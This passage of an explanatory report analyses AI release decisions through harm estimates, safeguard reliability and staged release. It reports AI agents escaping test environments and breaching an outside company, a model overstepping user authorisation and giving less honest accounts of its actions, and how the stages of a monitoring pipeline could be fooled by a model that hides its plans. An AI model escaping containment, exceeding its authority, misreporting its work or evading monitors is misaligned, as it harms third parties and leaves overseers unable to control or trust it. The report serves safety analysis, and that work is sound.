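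The language models had their safety classifiers off during the trial, which gave them an advantage. A real attacker might still do better than the participants, who could work on the tasks only in four-hour sessions and couldn't ask anyone for help, but would have to obtain the materials and equipment that the trial provided. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also didn't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do, so a risk model would still need experts' estimates of both.

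### When a few people bear most of the harm

Suppose the invented company's assistant causes one harmful event per million conversations, and 90% of the events occur in 1% of conversations. The rate in that group is:

*average rate × share of events ÷ share of conversations = 1 per million × 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90 per million*

The rate in the small group, which accounts for 1% of conversations, is 90 times the average. In the other 99%, the rate is about one in ten million. At general availability, with a billion conversations a week, 900 of the 1,000 weekly events would affect the small group.

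Over a year, someone who has ten conversations a week, all of the risky kind, has about a one in 22 chance of suffering a harmful event, compared with about one in 19,000 for someone whose conversations are never of that kind. People in a mental health crisis could be one group at the higher risk, and OpenAI's estimates suggest that they are a small fraction of users.

A random test is also much weaker evidence about the risky group than about the average. The company's 10,000 clean test conversations put an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the overall rate. If they were a random sample of real use, only about 100 would belong to the risky group, so the same rule would give an upper limit of 3 in 100 for that group. To reach 3 in 10,000 for the group, the company would need a million random conversations, or 10,000 chosen from the group. To choose them, it would have to know beforehand which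 group to look for.

The same event also harms some people more than others. A wrong dose that makes a healthy adult feel sick may kill a small child. Losing $500 is an annoyance to one person and means losing a month's food to another, but an average in dollars counts the two losses as equal.

### Harms that a count of conversations misses

If failures have a common cause, they can hurt many people in the same week. Suppose two systems each cause an average of 100 injuries a week. In the first, failures are independent, and nearly every week has between 70 and 130 injuries. In the second, a shared fault causes 10,000 injuries in one week out of 100 and none in the other 99. If local clinics can treat 200 people a week, they can keep up with injuries from the first system. In the second system's bad week, 9,800 people will go without prompt treatment, so each injury will do more damage on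 average.

AI systems are prone to shared faults because millions of people use the same model, and one update can change its answers to all of them overnight. The faulty CrowdStrike update had a similar effect. A four-week preview of the second system would have a 96% chance of ending without an injury.

Slow harms may involve no bad output. Suppose a student uses the assistant for every essay and gets good answers each time, but can't write one alone after a year. A grader that checks each conversation will find nothing wrong. To detect the harm, the company would have to follow people for months and compare them with similar people who don't use the assistant. Risk models like those described above don't solve this problem. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms that develop through a chain of effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

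Many victims never use the system. In the ransomware scenario, about 100 criminals attack up to 2,000 firms a year, so limiting the number of users would not limit harm to that many victims. Mukundan and colleagues describe a less visible case, in which an employer uses a system to predict how long applicants will stay in a job, treats a short predicted stay as a sign of laziness, and rejects the applicant. The prediction may be accurate on average, but it does not measure diligence, because people also leave jobs over bad working conditions.

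The company that sells a hiring system may never learn that the system wrongly rejected an applicant. The employer is satisfied, and the applicant may not know that a computer was involved. The employer's records don't reveal the mistake either, because they cover the performance only of people it hired. A team that relies on user complaints to discover harm is assuming that the people harmed are users. It should record that assumption and check it separately for each way people will use the system.

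### Averages, worst cases and limits for groups

Once a team has estimated the harm, it needs a rule for deciding how much is too much. Suppose the invented company is considering three versions of its assistant for the limited preview:

| Version | Expected harm per week | Worst plausible week | Yearly risk of serious harm in the most exposed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all questions itself | $1,000 | $50,000 | 1 in 22 |
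| Refers sensitive questions to a helpline | $1,500 | $60,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Can also order medicines | $800 | $20 million | 1 in 5,000 |

A team that minimises expected harm would choose the version that orders medicines, perhaps because it corrects many small mistakes in people's orders. Expected harm weights every outcome by its probability and lets the team compare different kinds of harm. But it depends heavily on the probability of the worst week, which is the number the team knows least about. It also allows small improvements for many people to offset a serious harm to a few.

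A worst-case limit would rule that version out if the company can't accept a $20 million loss. But it is hard to decide which worst cases are plausible, because almost any product can be linked to some imaginable disaster. A limit is easier to apply if it includes a probability. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues similarly suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage will exceed a given amount. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of flight records and tests of individual parts, but a developer has nothing comparable for a new model.

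Separate limits for each group would reject the version that answers everything itself. They protect people whom the other two rules can overlook, because a small group's losses may barely affect the average or the worst week's total. But the company must first decide which groups to check and find out who belongs to them, which may require sensitive information about its users. Small groups also provide little data. If the company checks 100 groups and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five groups will seem to exceed the limit even if none does.

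Whichever rule the team uses, its estimates will be ranges. Mukundan and colleagues propose asking whether an action remains justified across every value that the evidence allows. The range for ransomware damage with AI was $9 million to $1.75 billion a year. Someone willing to accept $5 billion would make the same decision anywhere in that range, but more precise estimates could settle the decision for someone whose limit is $100 million, because that limit falls inside the range.

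A team can also combine the rules by rejecting every version that breaks a worst-case or group limit, then choosing the one with the lowest expected harm from the rest. If the invented company accepts at most $1 million of harm in the worst week and a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 for any group, only the version with the helpline remains. By the company's own estimates, that version causes $700 a week more expected harm than the one that orders medicines. The company should record this figure next to the limits so that whoever approves them knows how much expected harm they add.

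## How far safeguards can be relied on

The invented company compared versions of its assistant by expected harm, and every figure included a guess at how much harm its safeguards prevent. How much this guess matters depends on what the model can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to help with serious harm, so the safeguards hardly matter. In a *control* case, the developer accepts that the model has the skill and argues that the safeguards keep the risk tolerably low. As models improve, developers can rely on inability cases for fewer releases.

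### What a release assumes about each safeguard

| Safeguard | What it does | What the release argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | The model also declines requests unlike those in its training |
| Classifiers | Screen requests and replies, and block some | They recognise new forms of misuse, and they run on every product built on the model |
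| Identity checks | Restrict powerful features to people the company has approved | Approved people rarely misuse the features, and nobody else uses their accounts |
| Monitoring | Looks for misuse and alerts staff | Someone reads the alert and acts before most of the damage |

These safeguards affect different parts of the formula for expected harm. Refusal training lowers prevalence, so any test of the finished model already includes its effect. Classifiers lower the share of harmful outputs that get through. Identity checks change who has access. Monitoring can limit how long someone keeps getting harmful outputs, though it may not stop the first one.

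A safeguard also has to be running. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not turned on its monitors for misbehaviour in the evaluations where this began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). If a monitor covers 80% of traffic and catches 90% of the misuse there, it catches 72% of all misuse, assuming misuse is equally common everywhere. It catches less if misuse is concentrated in the unmonitored traffic.

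A developer cannot calculate what share of misuse it catches from its own records, because they contain only the misuse it noticed. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on people it had caught using its model Claude for cyberattacks, fraud and other harmful purposes. In one operation, which Anthropic linked to China, the attackers hit about 50 organisations. *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (Indian Express, 2026) points out that Anthropic selected its most notable cases rather than surveying all use. The report is good evidence that serious misuse can get past a leading developer's safeguards, but nobody can use it to calculate what share Anthropic missed.

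Comparing two separate ways of finding misuse gives a rough estimate of how many cases both miss. Suppose monitoring identifies 60 misusers in a month and outside reports identify 50, with 30 people on both lists. Monitoring found 30 of the 50 people that outsiders reported, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all misusers, there are 100 in total. The two lists together contain 80 people, so about 20 escaped both. This assumes that misusers found by one method are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. Careless misusers are probably easier to find by either method, so the true number missed is likely to be higher than 20.

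### When layers fail together

Developers combine safeguards in the hope that one will stop what another lets through, an approach that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls "defense in depth". For two layers:

*share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses*

If two layers of safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first lets through, so 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both and the second layer adds nothing. The share could also fall below 1% if a developer designs the second layer to catch what the first misses.

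The invented company tests its filters on 200 known harmful outputs, as its register requires, and 20 get through, which is within the limit of 40. It then tests a second set of filters on the same 200 outputs, and 20 get through again. If the two sets failed independently, about two outputs would get past both, but the team counts 14.

This can happen even if the two sets of filters have nothing in common. Suppose 180 of the outputs came from clumsy requests, and each set misses 2% of them. The other 20 came from skilled users, and each set misses 82% of those. Each set then misses about 20 outputs. Within each group the two sets fail independently, so both miss about 82% of 82% of the skilled users' outputs, or 13 to 14 of the 20. Nearly all the outputs that get past both sets therefore come from skilled users, who are the most likely to do serious damage.

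The combined miss rate of 7% therefore applies only to this mix of attackers. If skilled users produced half of the outputs in real use, the same filters would miss about 34%. The mix may well shift in that direction after release, as clumsy users give up and determined ones keep trying.

Safeguard layers are more likely to fail together if developers train them on the same examples or build them on the same model, or if one configuration mistake can switch them all off. A team that claims its layers are independent should test them all on the same attacks and count how often they fail together.

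Extra layers do not always reduce the number of misses, as OpenAI's internal monitoring system illustrates. OpenAI described it in October 2026 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, and Diario TI summarises its four stages:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the numbers inside the model as it works. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms.
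2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reads the agent's whole history and can run code to check what happened.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

In this system, a person sees a case only if every stage passes it on, whereas either of two blocking filters can stop an attack on its own. With three stages that each pass on 90% of the real cases they receive, staff will hear about only 73% of real cases.

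A second monitoring stage can reduce the number of false alarms that staff have to check. In the invented company's limited preview, with a million conversations a week, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them would produce 10,000 false alarms a week. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 21 full-time staff. A second stage that dismisses 95% of the false alarms would leave work for one person, but the company would also miss any real cases that the stage dismissed.

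OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes do not flag. This catches only about one in 20 of the cases the probes miss, but it lets OpenAI estimate how many there are. Three cases in the sample would suggest about 60 in all the unflagged activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that training runs of the most advanced models and staff coding work skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

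The reviewer and the investigator both rely heavily on what the agent wrote, so a model that learned to keep incriminating plans out of its reasoning could mislead both. Network logs don't have this weakness, but OpenAI compares them with the transcript only in the last stage, which examines cases forwarded by the earlier stages.

### From red-team effort to real misuse

A *red team* attacks a system on the developer's behalf to find its weaknesses. It may report that it needed 40 hours to get past the safeguards, but a release team needs to know how much misuse to expect. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could use the first to estimate the second. The developer wants to show that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold. It has the red team attack the safeguards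 and estimates the effort needed to evade them. It enters that estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the extra effort would discourage misuse and how much risk would remain. The developer keeps updating the estimate during deployment so that it can respond when the safeguards weaken.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to use a model for a particular crime, and its help would raise each person's chance of success from 1% to 3%. Everyone who persists long enough gets past the safeguards:

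| | No safeguards | 40 hours to evade | 4 hours to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who persist | 100% | 5% | 40% |
| People who get the model's help | 1,000 | 50 | 400 |
| Extra successful crimes per year | 20 | 1 | 8 |

If the threshold is eight extra crimes a year, the developer can comfortably accept safeguards that take 40 hours to bypass, but can only just accept ones that take four. The weakest part of the argument is the share of criminals who would persist for 40 hours. A red team can measure the hours, but this share is a guess, and the estimated number of crimes is directly proportional to it. The red team's time may also differ from a criminal's. A skilled red team will probably be faster than most criminals, which makes the estimate cautious, but some criminals may be more skilled or have months to spend.

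The calculation also assumes that each person has to do the work separately. If one person spends 40 hours and then shares a method that still works, the others need almost no time, and the number of extra crimes rises towards 20. A safeguard is therefore much stronger if every evasion takes 40 hours than if only the first one does. To support the claim that every evasion takes that long, the red team has to test whether a successful method still works for other people and later requests, and how quickly the developer can block it.

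### How long safeguards hold and how fast staff respond

A safeguard result needs an expiry date because people share methods and models change. Clymer and colleagues use a reaction time of one month in their example. They call it an arbitrary stand-in for a developer's cautious estimate of the time it needs to notice a rising risk and reduce it before it passes the threshold. A developer that adopts this argument has to replace the month with its own figure, based on how quickly the risk could grow.

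In the example above, extra crimes start at a rate of one a year, and the threshold is eight a year. If a method of evasion spreads and the rate doubles every week, it will reach the threshold in three weeks. A developer that needs four weeks to respond would have to start at half a crime a year or less. A wider margin below the threshold can partly make up for a slower response, and vice versa, so a developer with slow procedures needs stronger safeguards at the outset.

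For monitoring, the response time includes the wait for the next check, the time until someone reads the alert, and the time they need to decide and act. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI checks its most closely watched work at the end of each agent turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. This matters because an agent can do a great deal in one long turn.

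The human part of the response can take much longer. Suppose that at general availability, people find a way past the invented company's filters at 6 p.m. on a Friday and obtain 500 harmful outputs an hour. If staff are on duty all weekend, the company might close the gap within an hour. If nobody reads the alert until 9 a.m. on Monday, people will have obtained 31,500 harmful outputs by then, even though the monitor worked equally well in both cases.

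Staff may also see a warning and fail to act on it. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments before the July breach. A company that relies on monitoring to justify a release should therefore state who receives alerts, at what hours, and whether that person may restrict access without asking anyone. It can test these arrangements with a drill.

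### Replaying the July incident

After the July incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity with the new monitors running. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to interrupt the agents.

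Passing the replay is weaker evidence than catching a new incident, though the test was worth doing because a monitor that missed the July agents would clearly be inadequate. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the system, so it could make sure the monitors looked for that kind of behaviour. The recorded agents also could not react to being watched or stopped. The replay tested only when an alert would arrive, so the claim that staff would have stopped the agents in time is still an assumption. Diario TI notes that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

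Catching a new incident can be stronger evidence that a monitor is good than passing a replay of an old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good monitor would catch 95% of new incidents and a poor one 40%. Once engineers have studied an incident, the good monitor has a 99% chance of passing a replay of it and the poor one 90%. If the monitor is equally likely to be good or poor at the start, the probability that it is good rises to about 52% after it passes a replay, but to about 70% after it catches a new incident.

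OpenAI also reported that in September a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. This is better evidence than the replay, because the model's behaviour was new and the incident also tested the human response. But it is only one incident, and it resembled the July escape. There is also a selection effect, because OpenAI might not have known about a similar escape if the monitors had missed it.

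Outside reviewers have found weaknesses that a replay of one incident might not reveal. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. They assessed the system as it was on 21 July, before much of the expansion. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

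All of this evidence concerns agents inside OpenAI. To rely on it for a public release, a team would have to assume that similar monitors also catch customers who deliberately misuse a model. These customers behave differently from a model in training, and they can try a new approach after the company blocks them.

### A release held back for its classifiers

Weak safeguards can be reason enough to hold a release. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models for this reason, as Amodei explained on 30 November 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the pause would last until Anthropic could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

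This wording implies that the standard rises with a model's capability, so classifiers that were good enough for one model may be inadequate for the next, even if they work as well as before. If each missed output could do five times as much damage, the miss rate would have to fall from 10% to 2% to keep expected harm the same, even if people attempted misuse no more often.

The passage does not name the models or the standard, so outsiders could not tell from it whether the classifiers had improved enough to end the pause. It also does not give the date the pause began. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, as the Bulgarian outlet Actualno reports in *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), so the pause did not cover every recent model.

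The essay also announced a six-week delay, which some reports confuse with the release pause. Anthropic postponed *pretraining*, the long first phase of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, and may extend the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, explains that Anthropic wanted time to meet higher standards of safety and security, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson's article presents the six weeks as a delay to the latest model's release, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* treats the two decisions separately. The release pause applies to new models that were otherwise due to launch, and its length depends on how soon the classifiers improve.

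## The costs of releasing too early and of waiting too long

Anthropic's pause avoided misuse that its classifiers would have missed, but it also had a drawback. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". A company can err by releasing a system before it finds a flaw that would have justified waiting, or by holding back a system whose benefits already outweigh its risks. Most steps that make one error less likely make the other more likely.

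### What each error costs

The most direct consequence of releasing too early is harm, and its expected size depends on the severity estimates described earlier. After a bad launch, a developer can also lose its users' trust or its freedom to set its own timetable. Anthropic released its model Fable in June 2026, and the US government then restricted it. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had already judged Mythos 5, the version without safeguards, too great a cyber risk for public release. If people could easily break Fable's safeguards, they would have access to most of Mythos 5's capabilities.

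Some effects of an early release remain after the developer withdraws the system. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of language models in secondary schools, where it may be impossible to end their use even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

The main drawback of waiting is that people go without the system's benefits. Suppose the invented company's assistant would prevent 50 medication errors a week and cause five. Each week of delay would then result in 45 more errors. Delay can also hold up defensive uses, which matter because Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Suppose criminals will have a comparable model in six months, and defenders need four months with the new one to repair their software. Defenders could still finish in time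 after a two-month delay, but a four-month delay would leave them exposed for two months. A developer that waits also learns later how people use the system.

People harmed by a bad release may complain, but someone who suffers a medication error that an earlier release would have prevented will never know that the delay harmed them. A team that judges its releases by complaints will therefore tend to wait too long. If it judges them by revenue, it will tend to release too early, because it sees every sale lost by waiting, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on people who aren't its customers.

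### A break-even calculation

Suppose full release is worth 1 unit a week, counting everyone affected. The company could first run a four-week limited stage, which would forfeit 90% of that value, or 3.6 units. A hidden flaw would cost 100 units at full release, and the limited stage would catch it in time in 80% of cases. If *p* is the chance that such a flaw exists, the stage prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × 100 × *p*, so it pays for itself if:

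*80p > 3.6*

*p > 4.5%*

The same calculation works for any set of inputs:

*break-even chance = (weeks × weekly value × share forfeited) ÷ (share of flaws caught × cost of a flaw)*

| One change to the example | Chance of a flaw above which the stage pays |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The stage forfeits 50% of the value | 2.5% |
| Full release is worth 2 units a week | 9% |
| The stage catches 40% of flaws | 9% |
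| The stage lasts eight weeks and catches no more | 9% |
| A flaw costs 20 units | 22.5% |
| A flaw costs 1,000 units | 0.45% |

A longer stage would normally catch more flaws. If another four weeks caught 80% of the flaws that the first four missed, the total caught would rise from 80% to 96%. The extra weeks would cost another 3.6 units and prevent an expected loss of only 16*p*, so they would be worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw exceeded 22.5%. A company that thinks the chance is 10% should therefore run the stage but not double its length.

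The team still has to estimate the chance of a flaw, which it cannot get from test results alone. If two of the company's last 20 releases had a serious flaw that its tests had missed, the team might start with an estimate of 10%. The other inputs are also uncertain. If a flaw could cost from 30 to 300 units and the stage could catch from 50% to 90% of flaws, the break-even chance ranges from 1.3% to 24%. The 10% estimate falls inside that range, so the team would need better figures to know whether the stage is worthwhile.

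The simple version also leaves out harm to people who use the system during the limited stage. If a flaw would do them 5 units of harm, the break-even chance rises slightly, to 4.8%. Whether the company loses the 3.6 units or only postpones them depends on when a successor replaces the model. If that date is fixed, those weeks of use are lost for good. If the replacement would also come four weeks later, part of the 3.6 units is only postponed.

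The answer also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Suppose the company receives half the benefits of release but would bear only 20 of the 100 units of harm. The company then gives up 1.8 units of benefit by running the stage and avoids an expected 16*p* units of harm, so the stage is worthwhile for it only if *p*, the chance of a flaw, is above 11.25%. If *p* is between 4.5% and 11.25%, the stage is worthwhile for everyone together but not for the company.

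### Economic models of how fast to adopt

Acemoglu and Lensman, economists at MIT, study the same gap between private and social costs across a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster. If a disaster comes, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the technology once:

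*yearly gain from using it > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × long-run loss from being stuck*

In the paper's numerical example, the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20%. If it is harmful, the disaster arrives at a rate of 5% a year, and half the sectors using the technology then cannot switch back. At the start, the right-hand side is therefore 20% × 5% × 50%, or 0.5%, of the long-run loss. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful, so the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The best course is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later.

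Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate exceeds the old one's by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if the difference is 1.8 points. The better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with its abilities, and because faster growth makes future output so valuable that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This result holds only where the damage would exceed what the technology produces. Where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

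The wait in this example is long partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is nothing to gain from it at first. If it were twice as good from the start, about a quarter of sectors should adopt it immediately in the slower-growth case, by the same formula. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. For a release team, the condition for adopting is more useful than the number of years. Waiting is worth more when a mistake is hard to reverse and when the team will know more later.

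Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harm is discovered only through use. In his two-period model, any harm is more likely to be discovered before the second period if more of the economy adopts AI in the first, and is certain to be discovered if the whole economy does.

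Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period when fully adopted, but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 per period. Without learning, nobody should adopt it, because the expected result per period is 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.2. But suppose trying it in the first period reveals whether it is safe, and users can give it up if it isn't. In the 60% of cases where it is safe, they gain another 1 in the second period. If later gains count for 90% as much as immediate ones, that adds 0.9 × 0.6 × 1, or 0.54, bringing the expected total to +0.34.

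In general, with a benefit *b*, damage *d*, a chance of harm *μ* and a weight *δ* on the second period, full adoption is worthwhile when:

*b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0*

*μ < (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb)*

With these numbers, the limit is about 49%, compared with 33% when there is no learning. (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the last bracket, which would put the limit at 90% but does not follow from the line before.) The results change when adoption is irreversible. Solving the model's payoff equations gives the best level of adoption in the first period:

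| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 35% | None | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | None | 100% | None |

When adoption is irreversible, learning from use makes an optimist more careful, because good news may come before full adoption. It makes a moderate pessimist more willing to start, because partial adoption may show that the technology is safe. If people learn about the technology only through the passage of time, they have no such reason to start early, and irreversibility can only favour waiting.

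Gans also argues that laboratories may miss some harms because people change their behaviour in response to a system. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but have wider effects once everyone uses it. On an IBM podcast panel about the limited launch of GPT-5.6, the engineer Chris Hay went further and favoured putting everything "out in the wild", so that everybody could discover the true problems and developers could fix them. He based this approach on open-source software. But people who have downloaded a model's weights may ignore the fix.

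How much a company can learn from a small release depends on how common the flaw is. In Gans's model, a release to 0.1% of users has a 0.1% chance of revealing harm, which is far too low for many faults. The invented company's preview reaches 0.1% of the users it expects at general availability. A flaw that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times a week in the preview, so the company would learn about it without exposing the other 99.9% of users. But a flaw that occurs once in 100 million conversations has only a 4% chance of appearing in four weeks of the preview, compared with about ten occurrences a week at general availability. Learning from use is therefore a good argument for some release, but it supports a large one only when the flaws of interest are very rare or depend on many people using the system at once.

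Some effects of a technology take time as well as use to appear. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning from both, with a developer that can expand its technology but never shrink it. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator and is more inclined to take risks. They propose that the regulator set an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the technology's scale that it adjusts as evidence arrives. Among the rules they consider, this gives the best worst-case result across everything the developer might learn and every degree of risk-taking the model allows. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

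The cap works because a risk-loving developer errs in a known direction, toward growing too fast. Such a developer stays below the cap only when keeping the option to stop is worth more to it than growing now, and that caution benefits society too. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a similar result for a regulator who is unsure what a developer will learn during research, and warns that some other flexible rules can perform extremely badly.

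Release stages resemble such a cap if the company admits more users as evidence arrives rather than on dates fixed in advance. A cap can prevent a developer from releasing too early, but not from waiting too long, for example because it fears bad publicity. The regulator must also decide how high to set the cap, which requires the same uncertain estimates of benefit and harm as before.

### Marginal risk and what rivals do

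A developer might accept all this and still argue that waiting achieves nothing because people can already get similar help elsewhere. OpenAI made a version of this marginal risk argument in 2019, when it took into account that several groups had already replicated GPT-2.

The argument depends on when the alternative becomes available. Suppose a model would contribute to 20 serious crimes a year, and a rival will publish an equivalent in three months. Releasing now adds about five crimes, the number expected before the rival's release. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to 12 months. If those gaps are typical, a rival will often catch up, but releasing first still adds harm in the months before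 it does. The developer must also check that the rival's model is as easy to misuse as its own. A similar score on a capability test doesn't show that, because the rival may have stronger safeguards.

A fair calculation also counts only the additional benefit. If a rival's model already provides 80% of the benefit, full release in the earlier example adds only 0.2 units a week. The four-week stage then loses 0.72 units of benefit, and the break-even chance falls from 4.5% to 0.9%. If the rival's model would also cause 80% of the harm, a flaw adds only 20 units of harm, and the break-even chance returns to 4.5%. A company that counts only the additional harm but all of the benefit will release too early.

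The total number of attacks can keep rising even when every developer correctly calculates the effect of its own model. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year, and each new model raises the number by 10%. The first developer compares the number of attacks with and without its model and finds that the model adds 10. The second starts from 110 and finds that its model adds 11. After five releases there are 161 attacks a year, although no developer raised the existing number by more than 10%. To prevent this, developers could compare their releases with a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed in a given year, as well as with the latest models.

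Developers can also reach the same result by predicting one another's behaviour. For example, five companies might have equally dangerous models that would lead to 20 crimes a year in total, whether one or all of them are released. Each company expects the others to release, concludes that its own release would add no crimes, and releases its model. Each is right about its own marginal risk, but together they could have prevented all 20 crimes by holding back.

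The conclusion changes if the companies are less certain what the others will do. If each of the other four independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that none of them releases is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The fifth company's release then adds about eight expected crimes. A company that says "others will do it anyway" should therefore record that claim in its assumption register with a probability and a date, and the entry should expire when a rival announces a delay.

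A report described by Fudan University argued that a single laboratory that paused development would fall behind its competitors without achieving its broader safety aims. The report therefore proposed a pause in several countries at once, provided that participants could verify it.

Amodei thinks that one company can still influence the others. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company known for responsible practices attracts staff, and rivals copy the practices to compete for the same people. He reports that other companies usually become interested in a practice once a few candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it. If he is right, anyone who treats rivals' behaviour as fixed will underestimate what a delay can achieve. But Amodei heads Anthropic and is describing its effect on competitors, and a safety practice is usually easier to copy than a delay. He also acknowledges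 that commercial competition pushes companies the other way.

### OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

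Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that the model was better than the existing GPT-6 Astra at writing and at handling complex jobs on its own. It also showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up on a task before finishing it. But it was worse at staying within what the user had authorised. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it could use outside tools or services even when that was unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done.

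Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task "hits friction", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. An agent often cannot tell whether an obstacle, such as a refused password, is a fault or a deliberate limit, so training it to keep trying can make it more likely to get around both.

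OpenAI gave no rates in these accounts, but invented ones show how the trade-off works. Suppose that in 1,000 difficult tasks the old model gives up needlessly 200 times and exceeds its authority five times, while the new model does so 100 and 15 times. If each needless failure costs the user $10, the new model saves $1,000. Suppose also that a user who hears about an unauthorised action can undo it for $20, while one the user never hears about costs $1,000:

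| | Old model | New model, equally honest | New model, less honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Share reported to the user | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Cost of unauthorised actions | $590 | $1,770 | $7,650 |

If the new model's reports were as honest as the old model's, its extra unauthorised actions would cost $1,180. This is slightly more than the new model saves, so a small improvement could turn the net loss into a net saving. If its reports were less honest, the extra actions would cost $7,060. The two faults that OpenAI found, more unauthorised actions and less honest reports, therefore make each other more expensive.

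Poor reporting also weakens the case for a limited release, because the company relies on that stage to reveal flaws. The break-even calculation compared a limited stage with full release, but a company can also hold the model back, which is worth zero. Suppose a model would be in use for 26 weeks and has a 50% chance of a flaw that costs 100 units, but nothing to fix if caught in time. Full release is worth 26 − 50, or −24 units. A four-week limited stage that catches 80% of flaws is worth 22.4 − 10, or +12.4. If misleading reports reduce the share caught to 40%, the limited stage is worth 22.4 − 30, or −7.6, and holding the model back becomes the best of the three options.

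Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra probably did less harm than these figures might suggest, since customers still had GPT-6 Astra and missed only the improvement over it. OpenAI also hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model. By December, outside testers were reporting on a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

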